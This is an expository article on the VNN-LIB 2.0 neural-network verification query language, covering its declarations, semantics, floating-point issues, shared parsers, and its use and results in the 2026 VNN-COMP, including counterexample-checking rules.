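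A declaration can list several inputs and outputs. Roy and colleagues give an example network that takes an image and ten numbers of metadata and returns a bounding box, as four 16-bit integers, and 1,000 class scores. The solver matches the declared inputs and outputs to the model's by their order, and can report an error if the shapes or types don't fit. If a network takes two images of the same size, from a left and a right camera, and a new export reverses them, the query still passes every type check, but its bounds apply to the wrong cameras. Matching by name would catch this mistake, but would break queries whenever a name changes.

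Authors can also refer to values inside the network. This query asks whether both hidden neurons of f can be positive at once:

```
(declare-network f
    (declare-input X float32 [1,2])
    (declare-hidden Z float32 [1,2] "relu_out")
    (declare-output Y float32 [1,1]))

(assert (and (> Z[0,0] 0.0) (> Z[0,1] 0.0)))
```

The answer is unsat, because x0 − x1 and x1 − x0 cannot both be positive. This file depends on the model's internal names, since "relu_out" must match the name of the Relu node's output in the ONNX graph. Re-exporting the model may therefore break a query about hidden values.

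### The swapped-input query

The previous section checked that f(a, b) = f(b, a) by merging two copies of f into one network. In VNN-LIB 2.0, the author can declare the two runs separately and leave the model file unchanged:

```
(declare-network f
    (declare-input X float32 [1,2])
    (declare-output Y float32 [1,1]))

(declare-network g
    (equal-to f)
    (declare-input U float32 [1,2])
    (declare-output V float32 [1,1]))

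(assert (and (>= X[0,0] 0.0) (<= X[0,0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[0,1] 0.0) (<= X[0,1] 1.0)))
(assert (== U[0,0] X[0,1]))
(assert (== U[0,1] X[0,0]))

(assert (or
    (>= (- Y[0,0] V[0,0]) 0.01)
    (<= (- Y[0,0] V[0,0]) -0.01)))
```

The two "==" lines swap the inputs, and anyone reading the query can check them. In the merged version, the swap was hidden in a weight matrix. Write a for X[0,0] and b for X[0,1]. The outputs are then

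Y[0,0] = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

V[0,0] = ReLU(b − a) + ReLU(a − b)

Both sums contain the same two terms, so their difference is 0 and the query is unsat. Rounding doesn't change this, because a − b and b − a round to numbers of the same magnitude and at most one of the two terms is positive.

### What a solver gains from "equal-to" and "isomorphic-to"

The line "(equal-to f)" guarantees that g is the same model file as f, not just another file that computes the same function. The solver can therefore load the weights once and, in the swapped-input query, reuse the bounds from the first run in the second.

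The type rules require the two networks' inputs and outputs to have matching shapes and element types. If both networks declare the same hidden value, its type and shape must match too. A third copy must refer to f directly, because "equal-to" may not point to a network that itself has an "equal-to" line. This doesn't limit what a specification can express, since g and a third network that both equal f also equal each other. It also means solver developers don't have to follow chains of references or detect circular ones.

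"isomorphic-to" is for networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. A solver can't simply copy bounds from one to the other, but it can pair up corresponding neurons and bound their differences. Suppose retraining changes f to

f′(x0, x1) = 1.1 · ReLU(x0 − x1) + ReLU(x1 − x0)

and the query asks whether f′ can exceed f by at least 0.2 for any input in the unit square. On its own, f ranges from 0 to 1 and f′ from 0 to 1.1. From these ranges alone, the difference could be as large as 1.1, so the solver can't rule out a counterexample. If it pairs the neurons, most terms cancel and the difference is 0.1 · ReLU(x0 − x1), which never exceeds 0.1. The query is unsat.

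Roy and colleagues say that sharing such deductions can drastically improve efficiency, but they give no measurements. The gain also depends on the solver having a method that uses the information. A solver without one can treat the networks as unrelated, apart from checking that the files match the declaration.

### What sat and unsat mean

A query consists of a version v, network declarations N and assertions A. Its meaning is a function of the models M that the user supplies:

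⟦v N A⟧(M) = ∃X : ⋀ ⟦a⟧ for every a in A, evaluated in Δ(N, M, X)

The problem is to decide whether, given the models M, some assignment X of tensors to the declared inputs makes every assertion true. The symbol ⋀ joins all the assertions with "and". Δ is the environment, a table that gives the value of every declared variable. The input values come from X, and the hidden and output values come from applying the models to them.

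For the swapped-input query, M assigns the same file to f and g. One assignment sets X to (0.5, 0.1) and U to (0.1, 0.5). Δ then contains Y = 0.4 and V = 0.4. All the assertions about the inputs hold, but the last assertion in the query fails, so this assignment is not a counterexample. The query is unsat because every other assignment also fails at least one assertion.

With a 1.0 file, an ordinary SMT solver could choose any value for Y_0. This definition prevents that, because an assignment contains only inputs and the models determine the outputs. It also specifies that the assertions describe a counterexample, whereas readers of 1.0 had understood the direction of a query in two ways.

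Ψ also defines the comparisons, so a float32 query follows floating-point rules. This matters if a network returns NaN ("not a number"), the result of an undefined calculation such as 0/0. Under the usual rules, every comparison with NaN is false except "!=". If a network returned NaN somewhere in the box, that point would violate the property "output below 0.5", but it would not count as a counterexample because it would not satisfy the query "output at least 0.5" either. To include such points, an author can add the alternative "(!= Y[0,0] Y[0,0])", which only NaN satisfies.

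### Types, and the permission to ignore rounding

Both sides of a comparison must have the same element type, and so must all the terms in a sum or product. Comparing a 16-bit integer with a float32 score is an error, and so is adding a float16 to a float32, even though converting the float16 to float32 would be harmless. A variable determines the type of the expression around it, so a comparison without any variables, such as "(<= 0.0 1.0)", is also an error.

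The rule gives each operation one definite meaning, but it clashes with an intended use of "isomorphic-to". Roy and colleagues mention comparing a network with a quantised version, which stores its numbers less precisely, and they allow isomorphic networks to have different element types. But if one network returns float32 scores and the other returns 8-bit integers, no assertion can compare the scores directly. Comparing them requires either versions that return the same type or the special type "real".

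Most networks run on floating-point numbers, but many solvers calculate as if the numbers were real. These solvers can return unsat for a property that fails on an actual computer. Take the network

r(x) = (x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000

with x between 0.9 and 1.1. Over the real numbers r(x) = x, so the query "output at most 0.5" is unsat. In 32-bit arithmetic the first sum rounds to 100,000,000 and the output is 0, which satisfies the query.

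Roy and colleagues did not want to declare such solvers incompatible with the standard, so they let whoever writes a query decide whether the solver may treat the network as a function on real numbers. Giving every variable the type "real" allows this, and the query writer accepts that the result may not hold for the program that actually runs. If the variables have the type float32, the solver is not allowed to do this. Version 1.0 files used "Real" for everything, so they could not express this choice.

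Roy and colleagues reuse the idea of a network theory to define the semantics of real-valued queries. From Ψ, they build a second theory whose only element type is "real". This theory keeps the same model files, requires only that their shapes match the declarations, and interprets each model as a function on real numbers. The definitions of queries and assertions stay the same.

By definition, the correct answer to a real-valued query is the answer over the real numbers, so a solver must ignore the computer's rounding and is not merely allowed to. For r, a solver that modelled the rounding perfectly would answer sat, which is correct for the deployed program but wrong for the real-valued query.

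### The version in Agda

Roy and colleagues also wrote the whole standard in Agda, a proof assistant, so that Agda could check that its definitions are compatible. For instance, Agda would reject semantics that used a variable the type rules did not provide, an error that a reader of the prose might miss. *VNNLIB 2.0* (2026) is the frozen copy of this Agda formalisation, version 1.1.0 from 28 April.

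Researchers can also use it to prove that a program which rewrites queries preserves their meaning. Some of these proofs hold for any network theory. For example, splitting an "and" into two assertions never changes the answer. A proof about rearranging arithmetic may have to specify the theory, because replacing (x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 with x is correct for real numbers but not for float32.

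Agda checks the definitions of VNN-LIB. It cannot check whether a particular Ψ describes ONNX correctly, and it does not verify the C++ parser, which is a separate program. Roy and colleagues say the parser complies with the grammar and type rules but report no proof.

### Shared parsers

The release included the Agda library and parsers for C++, Python and Julia. Ladner and colleagues also list a parser for OCaml. Daggitt's announcement describes three steps for upgrading a solver: adding the library, changing the code that reads the property, and supporting the new command line. He also planned to have a team of students offer to upgrade existing solvers.

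The Python package, available on PyPI as *vnnlib*, parses a file into a type-checked tree. It can then convert the query into the form that earlier competitions used, so a team can keep much of its older code. It can also rewrite the assertions as a list of alternatives, which suits bound propagation. That list can become very long, since 20 assertions with two alternatives each give more than a million combinations.

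The package can also simplify arithmetic into linear form. This is safe for real-valued queries but may change the answer for float32 queries, as the example with 100,000,000 shows, because the simplified expression omits some of the original's rounding steps.

In the announcement, the developers report that their parsers are between 2 and 1,000 times faster than those of "some existing solvers", but they name neither the solvers nor the files they tested. A large gain is plausible for at least some tools, since *TorchVNNLIB*'s developer reports slow text parsing. But a factor of 1,000 could come from a single badly written parser, and faster parsing has little effect on a run in which verification takes minutes.

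### Asking a solver what it supports

Few solvers can handle everything in version 2.0. The standard therefore defines named subsets of the language, called "logics" as in SMT-LIB, and a command-line interface through which a solver reports what it supports. A solver can report, for instance, that it accepts only queries with a single network. Solver developers can then adopt the new format without first adding support for hidden values or several networks, and a program that generates queries can check whether a solver supports a query before sending it.

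The *VNN-LIB Solver Database* collects these reports. Its scripts install each registered solver, run its "supports" command, record the answer and delete the solver again. Users can then search by requirement:

```
vnnfilter --arithmetic POLY --operators Conv
```

This looks for solvers that support convolution and, judging by the name, polynomial arithmetic. Shriver and colleagues had to compile such an operator list by hand in 2021. The database still relies on each solver's own list of supported operators. A solver that lists Conv may compute only loose bounds for it, or may handle some of its settings incorrectly.

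### What the language still cannot express

The grammar includes addition, subtraction, multiplication, comparisons, and the logical operators "and" and "or". It has no sine, division or quantifiers ("for every" and "there exists").

Authors can often work around the missing division. If Y1 is always positive, Y0/Y1 ≤ 2 is the same as Y0 ≤ 2 · Y1. Sine is harder to replace. In the simplified power-grid example, the flow is 10 · sin(θ) and must not exceed 2. Since sin(θ) never exceeds θ for positive θ, an author could check whether 10 · θ can exceed 2. An unsat answer would prove that the limit holds. But at θ = 0.2005, the true flow is about 1.99 and the substitute gives 2.005, so the verifier could report a violation that does not exist. An exact check still requires putting the sine into the network.

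VNN-LIB 2.0 allows two variables to be multiplied, so conditions can be polynomial, but Daggitt and colleagues note that few solvers support nonlinear constraints.

Vehicle's compiler handles quantifiers by turning "for every" into a question about existence, the only kind that solvers accept. Some specifications need more than one query, such as one that requires f to be symmetric and also to reach an output of at least 0.5 somewhere. The compiler then produces two queries, the first of which must be unsat and the second sat, and a tree that records how to combine the answers. VNN-LIB has no notation for this tree, so the tree remains part of the compiler.

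A query may contain only the networks' own variables, and this rule also reflects how the solvers work. Daggitt and colleagues explain that most solvers pass bounds through the network, which requires a fixed set of inputs and outputs.

### Mixed opsets and the missing theory for ONNX

All models in a query must use the same opset, which makes it harder to compare networks, one of the main reasons for allowing several in a query. An engineer who wants to compare a new network with one exported three years earlier will often have files with different opsets. Converting the older file makes the query possible, but the verifier then checks the converted file rather than the one in use. Roy and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that discussions are under way about accepting different but compatible opsets.

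The larger gap is that a query has a complete meaning only once someone has supplied a network theory for the ONNX version it uses. Roy and colleagues argue correctly that they could define VNN-LIB rigorously even though ONNX lacks a formal semantics, but their definition depends on that theory. If two teams disagree about how an operator works, they can use the standard to trace the disagreement to the function that Ψ assigns to the model, but not to resolve it.

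ONNX's documentation is not enough to define that function for floating-point networks. A network theory must assign one output to each input, but ONNX does not specify the order of additions, which affects rounding. Whoever writes the theory would have to choose an order, and the resulting proofs would apply only to programs that follow it. Real-valued queries avoid this problem because the order of additions does not change the result, but they still need a definition of every operator. The ONNX working group on a safety-related profile could provide definitions for part of the standard once it publishes its results.

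Roy and colleagues have also received proposals for new features. One is support for a network's derivatives, which would let an author state that an output never falls as an input rises, without declaring two runs of the network. Another is a common format for proof certificates, so that an independent program could check any solver's unsat answer. That program would also need a network theory, because whether a proof about a network is valid depends on what the network computes.

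## The first competition with VNN-LIB 2.0

Verifier teams had about seven months to adapt to VNN-LIB 2.0 before the 2026 competition. Daggitt asked for comments on the new version through the field's mailing list, *vnn-list*, on 31 July 2025 and announced the finished standard there on 14 December. Ben Wooding of Vanderbilt University sent the *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (2026) on 21 February. Benchmark authors submitted proposals between April and June, and the teams submitted their tools by mid-July. VNN-COMP's website also lists a tutorial introducing tool developers to the parser libraries.

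### Two property files for most instances

All 24 benchmarks in the regular track came with property files in both versions of the language. So did two of the six in the extended track. The other four had only 2.0 files, with 50 instances each, so about 94% of the competition's 3,618 instances could still be read in the old format. (One overview in the report by Ladner and colleagues labels ml4acopf, ViT and several others as extended. Those labels probably date from an earlier year, since the benchmark statistics and the results both put these benchmarks in the regular track.)

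According to Ladner and colleagues, the tools could handle most of the 2.0 files and fell back to the 1.0 version when a file contained a construct they did not support. This made the change easier for the teams, but it weakened the principle that every verifier gets the same two files. On a regular benchmark, one tool may have read the 1.0 file and another the 2.0 file. If a conversion script had mixed up two inputs, the tools would have solved different problems under the same instance number. The two versions can also differ in meaning without a conversion error, because a 1.0 file declares every number as "Real", while a 2.0 file can specify float32. For a network like r in the previous section, whose output depends on rounding, the correct answer changes with the type.

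The 1.0 and 2.0 files for a benchmark had to express the same query about the same network, so a 2.0 file in the regular track could not contain a query that 1.0 could not express. LinearizeNN, for example, still has the skip connection that its authors added because a 1.0 file could not compare inputs with outputs. Only the four benchmarks without 1.0 files could include queries that required 2.0.

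### What the four new benchmarks ask

Ladner and colleagues had not received descriptions of these four benchmarks when they wrote their report, but the benchmarks' names and statistics give a fair idea of what they require.

The name of "adaptive cruise control non-linear" suggests conditions that multiply variables. The distance a car needs to stop, for instance, grows with the square of its speed. If the brakes slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, it needs v²/10 metres to stop from a speed of v, which is 40 metres at 20 metres per second. A reasonable rule is that the network must not accelerate when the gap to the car ahead is shorter than that. With the gap as the first input, the speed as the second and the acceleration as the output, a counterexample satisfies:

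```
(assert (>= (* X[0,1] X[0,1]) (* 10.0 X[0,0])))
(assert (> Y[0,0] 0.0))
```

A verifier can start by bounding both sides of the first line. For speeds between 18 and 20, the left side lies between 324 and 400. If the gap is between 45 and 60 metres, the right side is at least 450, so the line never holds and the answer is unsat whatever the network outputs. If the gap is between 30 and 45 metres, the two ranges overlap, so the verifier has to split the region or examine the network.

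It is not entirely clear whether such conditions were new to the language. Ladner and colleagues list nonlinear operations among the improvements in 2.0, but Roy and colleagues write that the new version has the same arithmetic operations as the old one. Version 1.0 had no written grammar, so both can be right. Multiplication may have been permitted in principle while most tools' parsers accepted only linear conditions.

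"Isomorphic ACAS Xu" presumably compares two networks with the same structure but different weights, which is the case "isomorphic-to" was introduced for in 2.0. The 45 ACAS Xu networks all have the same layers, so any two of them qualify. The benchmark could check whether their scores can differ by more than some margin on the same input. The statistics list 50 networks, more than the original 45, so either each pair is counted as one entry or altered copies are included.

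"Smart-turn multimodal" has a single network, and "multimodal" means that it takes several kinds of data, such as sound and images. A 2.0 file can declare each input separately with its own shape. In version 1.0, a benchmark author would have to join the inputs into one list and add nodes to the network to split the list again.

### A monotonicity query

The remaining benchmark, "monotonic ACAS Xu", tests monotonicity, meaning that an output should never fall (or never rise) when one input rises and the others stay the same. The statistics list 31 networks for its 50 instances, about the number expected from picking one of the 45 networks at random for each instance.

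Version 1.0 could express a limited form of monotonicity. The Collins RUL CNN benchmark, whose networks predict how long an aircraft component will last, checks shifts of 5% to 20% away from a given point. Because the point is fixed, an author can compute the network's output there and write that number into the file. For example, f outputs 0.5 at (0.5, 0), so a 1.0 file can be used to check whether the output can drop below 0.5 when the first input ranges from 0.5 to 0.6 and the second stays at 0. It cannot, but this result applies only to that starting point. A query that covers every starting point has to describe two runs of the network.

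The following query does this for f on the unit square. It illustrates the technique and is not one of the competition's files:

```
(declare-network f
    (declare-input X float32 [1,2])
    (declare-output Y float32 [1,1]))

(declare-network g
    (equal-to f)
    (declare-input U float32 [1,2])
    (declare-output V float32 [1,1]))

(assert (and (>= X[0,0] 0.0) (<= X[0,0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[0,1] 0.0) (<= X[0,1] 1.0)))
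(assert (and (>= U[0,0] 0.0) (<= U[0,0] 1.0)))

(assert (>= U[0,0] X[0,0]))
(assert (== U[0,1] X[0,1]))

(assert (<= (- V[0,0] Y[0,0]) -0.01))
```

X is the starting point and U is the shifted one. Under the two lines after the bounds, the first input may only rise and the second must stay the same. The last line describes a violation, in which the output falls by at least 0.01.

The answer is sat. With X = (0, 1) and U = (0.5, 1), the output falls from 1 to 0.5, because f measures the distance between its two inputs and the shift brings them closer.

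On the small box, where x0 lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x1 between 0 and 0.2, f equals x0 − x1. Raising x0 can therefore only raise the output, so the answer is unsat. A verifier that bounds the two runs separately cannot prove this, because it finds only that each output lies between 0.2 and 0.6, which would allow a fall of 0.4.

A verifier can do better by recording how the runs depend on each other. Zonotopes, a standard way to do this, write every value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns that each lie between −1 and 1. Call the unknowns a, b and c, and let t be the amount by which the first input rises:

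X[0,0] = 0.5 + 0.1a

X[0,1] = 0.1 + 0.1b

t = 0.1 + 0.1c

The first input of the second run is X[0,0] + t, and its second input is X[0,1]. (This allows the shifted input to reach 0.8, slightly outside the box, which does no harm to an unsat proof.) The two outputs are then

Y[0,0] = 0.4 + 0.1a − 0.1b

V[0,0] = 0.5 + 0.1a − 0.1b + 0.1c

Subtracting Y from V cancels a and b and leaves 0.1 + 0.1c, which is never negative. The output therefore cannot fall, and the query is unsat. The terms cancel only if the verifier uses the same a and b in both runs.

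The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, so a query about two runs has ten. If four inputs must be the same in both runs, six values are free to vary, one more than in an ordinary ACAS Xu query. That is a modest increase for tools that split the input region. The proof is harder mainly because each run passes through 300 ReLU neurons, many of which may switch between active and inactive. When they switch, the terms from the two runs no longer cancel exactly.

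### Results on the four benchmarks

Six of the 13 tools solved at least one of the 200 instances. Each cell in the table lists the number of unsat answers, then the number of sat answers. A dash means the tool does not appear in the benchmark's results.

| Tool | Cruise control | Isomorphic | Monotonic | Smart-turn | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 34 + 16 | 46 + 4 | 0 + 50 | 0 + 50 | 200 |
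| Vibecheck | 32 + 17 | 34 + 4 | 0 + 50 | 0 + 50 | 187 |
| PyRAT | 32 + 17 | 40 + 0 | 0 + 50 | – | 139 |
| CORA | – | 28 + 4 | 0 + 47 | – | 79 |
| NNV | 18 + 1 | – | 0 + 50 | – | 69 |
| n2v | 23 + 16 | – | – | – | 39 |

Every solved instance in the monotonic and smart-turn sets is sat. A tool could solve them by reading the query, running the networks on suitable inputs and reporting a violation, without proving anything about two runs at once. NNV's team says its tool first searches for counterexamples by simulation and computes bounds only if the search fails, so its 50 monotonic results may come entirely from that search. The ACAS Xu networks were apparently far from monotonic in the sense the benchmark checks, which is unsurprising if they were not trained to be monotonic.

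The isomorphic set is much better evidence that tools can reason about two networks together, because 46 of its 50 instances are unsat. Only four tools appear in its results. If a tool loaded the first network's weights for both declarations, every difference between the outputs would be 0, and it would answer unsat on every instance, including the four that are sat. PyRAT found none of the four counterexamples but received no penalty, so it evidently did not make this mistake.

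In the cruise-control set, α,β-CROWN solved all 50 instances and reported 16 as sat, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17. At least one instance therefore received opposite answers, but no tool lost points. This is probably because the rules give full credit to a counterexample whose output misses the stated limit by no more than 0.0001, and don't count the opposite answer as wrong in that case.

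All five tools that solved cruise-control instances also solved some of ml4acopf, whose networks contain quadratic and trigonometric functions. CORA does not appear in the results for either benchmark, although it handled both ACAS Xu sets. This suggests that parsing the nonlinear conditions was easier than bounding them. Even if a tool's parser accepts a condition that contains a multiplication, the tool cannot use it without a rule for bounding multiplication. A tool that already has such a rule for multiplications inside a network can treat the one in the property as one more step of the network.

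### How tools coped with the new format

Only three of the 13 teams mention a version of VNN-LIB in their descriptions. PyRAT's team extended the tool to handle queries with several inputs or networks, and credits this to its "relational zonotopic domains", which follow the same principle as the worked example. But PyRAT solved nothing in the smart-turn set. The team says it entered every benchmark, so the tool may have run out of time or been unable to analyse the network.

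Agate accepted 2.0 files, but its parser, which David Shriver had written himself, did not yet support strict inequalities. A tool without this support has to reject the second line of the cruise-control example. Reading ">" as "≥" instead would be worse, because the tool could then report a violation that does not exist. Shriver entered none of the four 2.0-only benchmarks, and a separate bug in Agate's counterexamples lowered its score far more.

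SobolBox accepted only 1.0 files. It uses Z3, a general SMT solver, to extract the input bounds from the property. Z3 can read 1.0 files because they look almost exactly like SMT-LIB, but 2.0 files use syntax such as "declare-network" and "X[0,0]", which has no meaning in SMT-LIB. To support 2.0, SobolBox's developer would need to add a parser or a conversion step.

CORA's team listed the isomorphic and monotonic sets among its benchmarks but did not explain how CORA reads them. NNV scored in two sets available only in VNN-LIB 2.0, but its list omits both, so these lists do not reliably show what a tool supports.

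### Was VNN-LIB 2.0 widely adopted?

Ladner and colleagues conclude that tool developers widely adopted the new format, and they take this as a sign that the community wants to verify more complex properties. Benchmark authors did adopt it widely, supplying 2.0 files for all 30 benchmarks. Adoption by the tools is harder to assess, because a team could read the regular track's 2.0 files by having the official Python parser convert them to the older form. Sharing parsers is useful progress because it removes many of the small differences between the 1.0 readers, but it does not mean that a tool can compare two networks or handle nonlinear conditions.

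By the stricter standard, adoption was limited. Fewer than half of the tools solved any 2.0-only instance, and only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck scored on all four 2.0-only benchmarks. The participants' votes also suggest limited adoption, since none of the four benchmarks received votes from at least half of the participants, the threshold for entering the regular track. The format cannot fully explain this result, because two benchmarks with 1.0 files also fell short.

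Teams also had little to lose by ignoring the new features. Ladner and colleagues list the tools in the same order as the regular track's ranking, and NeuralSAT came fourth without entering the extended track. With seven months to prepare, a team could reasonably spend its time on the 24 benchmarks that determined its place.

The first competition after the release was a respectable start for a language that was seven months old. Six tools from five groups solved problems about the original networks that could not be expressed in VNN-LIB 1.0.

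### Vibecheck

Vibecheck came second in both tracks. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software whose developers describe what they want and let an AI system write most of the code. Vibecheck combines several established methods, including zonotopes, optimised linear bounds and integer programming, with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that Wehbe and Bak describe as "maybe new".

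In the regular track, Vibecheck scored 2,278.6 points against 2,344.0 for α,β-CROWN, a tool with years of published research behind it. Vibecheck had the best score, alone or tied, on 15 of the 24 benchmarks. More than half of the gap between them came from the traffic-sign benchmark, where Vibecheck found 22 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 36. nnenum, the older verifier that Wehbe and Bak also entered with a colleague, came eleventh with 489.3 points, though it ran on a machine without a graphics processor.

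The shared formats very likely helped, although the developers' description does not discuss their contribution. In 2021, nnenum could run only one of Shriver and colleagues' 19 benchmarks without DNNV. By 2026, a new verifier that could read ONNX and VNN-LIB had thousands of test problems from the start, many with answers from earlier competitions. At least 15 of the 24 regular benchmarks have a label from 2022, 2023 or 2024. A programming tool can run each new version of the verifier on these files and look for disagreements. If an earlier competition confirmed a counterexample for an instance and the new verifier returns unsat, the verifier has a bug, and nobody has to work out the correct answer by hand to find it.

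Because the same files were public, the developers could have fitted Vibecheck to familiar problems. It solved 187 of 200 instances in the four new sets, which is evidence against this, although 121 of those 187 required only a counterexample. Bak also had more experience than a typical newcomer. He had developed nnenum and the 1.0 example parser, so he knew the formats and the best methods before he began.

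It is harder to judge how far to trust a verifier whose developers did not write most of its code. In the regular track, Vibecheck gave 1,947 unsat answers, and no other tool refuted any of them with a valid counterexample. That is a strong record, but it comes from testing, since the competition did not require checkable proofs of unsat answers. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a longer-term goal.

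### Moving fully to 2.0

The organisers aim to use only VNN-LIB 2.0 in 2027, together with the standard's command-line interface. In 2026, each team still had to supply its own scripts to prepare and run its tool on an instance. The rules defined an instance as one network, one property and one time limit. That definition does not suit a query about two networks, because the solver has to match each network file to its declaration. VNN-LIB 2.0 uses the declared network names to do this. With a common interface, the organisers could also start every tool in the same way and maintain less code.

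Dropping the 1.0 files would also remove the fallback for teams whose parsers reject some 2.0 constructs. Those teams would have to fix their parsers, and SobolBox could not enter in its present form. Benchmark authors would no longer need to keep their 2.0 properties within the limits of 1.0, so the new features could appear in the regular track if enough participants vote for benchmarks that use them.

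## Checking counterexamples when tools disagree

Two verifiers can give opposite answers on the same files without either making a mistake. Roy and colleagues point out that many verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but the network runs in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of almost every step. When an output is close to the boundary between satisfying and violating a property, rounding can change the answer. The competition's organisers therefore need a rule for which counterexamples to accept, and they tightened it in 2026.

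### The query "output at least 0.6"

On the small box, where x0 runs from 0.4 to 0.6 and x1 from 0 to 0.2, f equals x0 − x1, and over the real numbers only the corner (0.6, 0) satisfies the query. With 32-bit inputs, the answer depends on how the verifier reads the constant 0.6. The two closest 32-bit numbers are about 0.599999964 and 0.600000024. If the verifier treats 0.6 as exact, only the lower number lies inside the box, so the largest output falls about 0.000000036 short of the limit and the query is unsat. If the verifier rounds the constants in the file to 32 bits, the upper bound on x0 and the limit on the output both become 0.600000024, and the query is sat.

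Rounding moves the other edges too. The lower edge at 0.4 becomes 0.400000006, which shrinks the box slightly, and the upper edge at 0.2 becomes 0.200000003, which enlarges it. Switching to 64-bit numbers greatly reduces the error but does not eliminate it, because the closest 64-bit number to 0.6 is still about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ too small.

Benchmark authors can avoid the ambiguity by choosing numbers such as 0.5 or 0.625, which a computer stores exactly. That is rarely possible when the bounds come from data, such as pixel values divided by 255.

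Rounding also affects the verifier's own calculations. The query "output at most 0.2" is sat over the real numbers, at (0.4, 0.2). A verifier that rounds each bound to the nearest 32-bit number computes the smallest output as 0.400000006 − 0.200000003 = 0.200000003. If it compares this with an exact 0.2, it wrongly returns unsat. A verifier can avoid this error by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The lower bound of x0 then becomes 0.399999976 and the smallest computed output is about 0.199999973, so the verifier can no longer rule out a counterexample. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness, but their 2026 description in the report by Ladner and colleagues limits the claim to runs on a CPU. That year they entered PyRAT on a machine with a GPU.

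Some properties hold for every real input and fail only because of rounding. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, the activation function x/(1 + |x|). Over the real numbers, it never decreases as x increases. In 32-bit arithmetic, SoftSign(15) is 0.9375, but SoftSign(15.00000286) is about 0.93749994. The value falls because the denominator, 16.00000286, lies halfway between two 32-bit numbers and the computer rounds it up to about 16.00000381, so the denominator grows by a larger proportion than the numerator. A monotonicity query about a network with a single SoftSign neuron is therefore unsat over the real numbers but sat for the program that runs.

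These errors accumulate in larger networks. Fast methods for computing convolutions also rearrange the arithmetic, so two programs can get different outputs from the same ONNX file. Manino and colleagues cite earlier research in which such differences were large enough to invalidate many proofs from neural network verifiers.

### The burden of proof

The competition gives the burden of proof to the tool that claims a violation. Along with the answer sat, the tool has to write a witness to a file. For the query "output at least 0.5" on f, the file would look roughly like this:

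```
sat
((X_0 0.55)
 (X_1 0.0)
 (Y_0 0.55))
```

A tool that submits a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and any tool that answered unsat on the same instance loses 150. A tool that submits an invalid counterexample also loses 150, so a tool that guessed would have to be right 15 times out of 16 to break even. The penalty deters unsat guesses less, because the organisers count an unsat answer as correct unless some tool finds a valid counterexample.

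The last line of the file contains the network's output. In 2025 some tools left this line out, and others reported an output that differed from the one ONNX Runtime computed. The rules did not cover these cases. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the organisers discarded all reported outputs and ran ONNX Runtime on the inputs.

That decision was sensible because the input determines the output. Suppose a tool misreads one of f's weights as 1 instead of −1 and so computes x0 + x1 on the small box. It submits the witness (0.45, 0.05) with an output of 0.5. ONNX Runtime returns 0.4, so the witness fails. The reported output still helps identify the cause, since a difference of 0.1 suggests a misread network, while a difference of 0.00000003 suggests rounding.

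### The problem with the old tolerance

Editions before 2026 allowed for rounding by accepting witnesses that violated the constraints by up to a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues object that this changes the problem. If the tolerance applies to the input region, a tool may search a slightly larger region than the file specifies, and an unsat query can become sat.

For example, suppose the tolerance is 0.0001 and the query asks whether f can reach 0.6002 on the small box. The largest output in the box is 0.6, so the correct answer is unsat. But a tool could submit x0 = 0.6001 and x1 = −0.0001. Each input is outside its bound by 0.0001, which the tolerance allows, and the output is 0.6002. The organisers would then have to accept both unsat, which is correct for the original query, and sat, which is correct for the relaxed query.

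A tolerance on inputs is more dangerous than a tolerance on outputs because the network can magnify input errors, while an output tolerance of 0.0001 stays at 0.0001. In f, two input errors of 0.0001 add up to 0.0002. VGGNet16 has 150,528 inputs, and a network that added that many inputs together could shift its output by about 15 if each input moved by 0.0001.

### The rule in 2026

The new rule therefore treats inputs and outputs differently. The input must meet the constraints exactly. The organisers then run the network on it with ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 and compare the output with the original constraints. There are three possible results:

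| Input | Output from ONNX Runtime | Class | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| meets all constraints | meets all constraints | CORRECT | full points; refutes unsat answers |
| meets all constraints | misses by at most 0.0001 | CORRECT_WITH_TOLERANCE | full points; does not refute unsat answers |
| violates a constraint | any | INCORRECT | loses 150 points |

A witness is also INCORRECT if its output misses by more than 0.0001. The middle class is for borderline cases, where the tool that reported sat may have found a real counterexample that ONNX Runtime rounds the other way. That tool keeps its points, and so do the tools that answered unsat.

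Ladner and colleagues do not specify what precision the checker uses for the constants in the property file, and how the rule applies to "output at least 0.6" depends on that precision. The next table assumes that the checker first converts the witness to 32 bits, because the network receives the 32-bit version as input.

| Checker reads 0.6 as | x0 in the witness (x1 = 0) | Result |
|---|---|---|
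| exactly 0.6, or the closest 64-bit number | 0.600000024 | INCORRECT: outside the box |
| exactly 0.6, or the closest 64-bit number | 0.599999964 | CORRECT_WITH_TOLERANCE: output about 0.00000004 too low |
| the closest 32-bit number | 0.600000024 | CORRECT |
| the closest 32-bit number | 0.599999964 | CORRECT_WITH_TOLERANCE: output about 0.00000006 too low |

The result can also depend on whether the checker converts the input to 32-bit before or after comparing it with the bounds. Suppose the witness file contains "0.6" and the upper bound is also 0.6. If the checker compares them in 64-bit arithmetic first, the input passes. The checker then converts the input to 0.600000024 for ONNX Runtime, the output exceeds the limit, and the checker marks the witness CORRECT, even though the network ran on a point outside the box. A verifier that answered unsat would lose 150 points, but it would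 earn 10 if the checker converted the input before comparing it.

The rule also makes the result depend on ONNX Runtime's arithmetic, including its rounding. The network r takes an input between 0.9 and 1.1, adds 100,000,000 and then subtracts it again. Over the real numbers it returns the input unchanged, but in 32-bit arithmetic it returns 0. For the query "output at most 0.5", a verifier that reasons about real numbers correctly answers unsat and loses points when another tool submits x = 1. For "output at least 0.9" it answers sat, but ONNX Runtime computes an output of 0 for its witness. That is 0.9 below the bound, far more than the tolerance allows. Competition networks are unlikely to have rounding errors this large, but a tolerance of 0.0001 covers only small ones.

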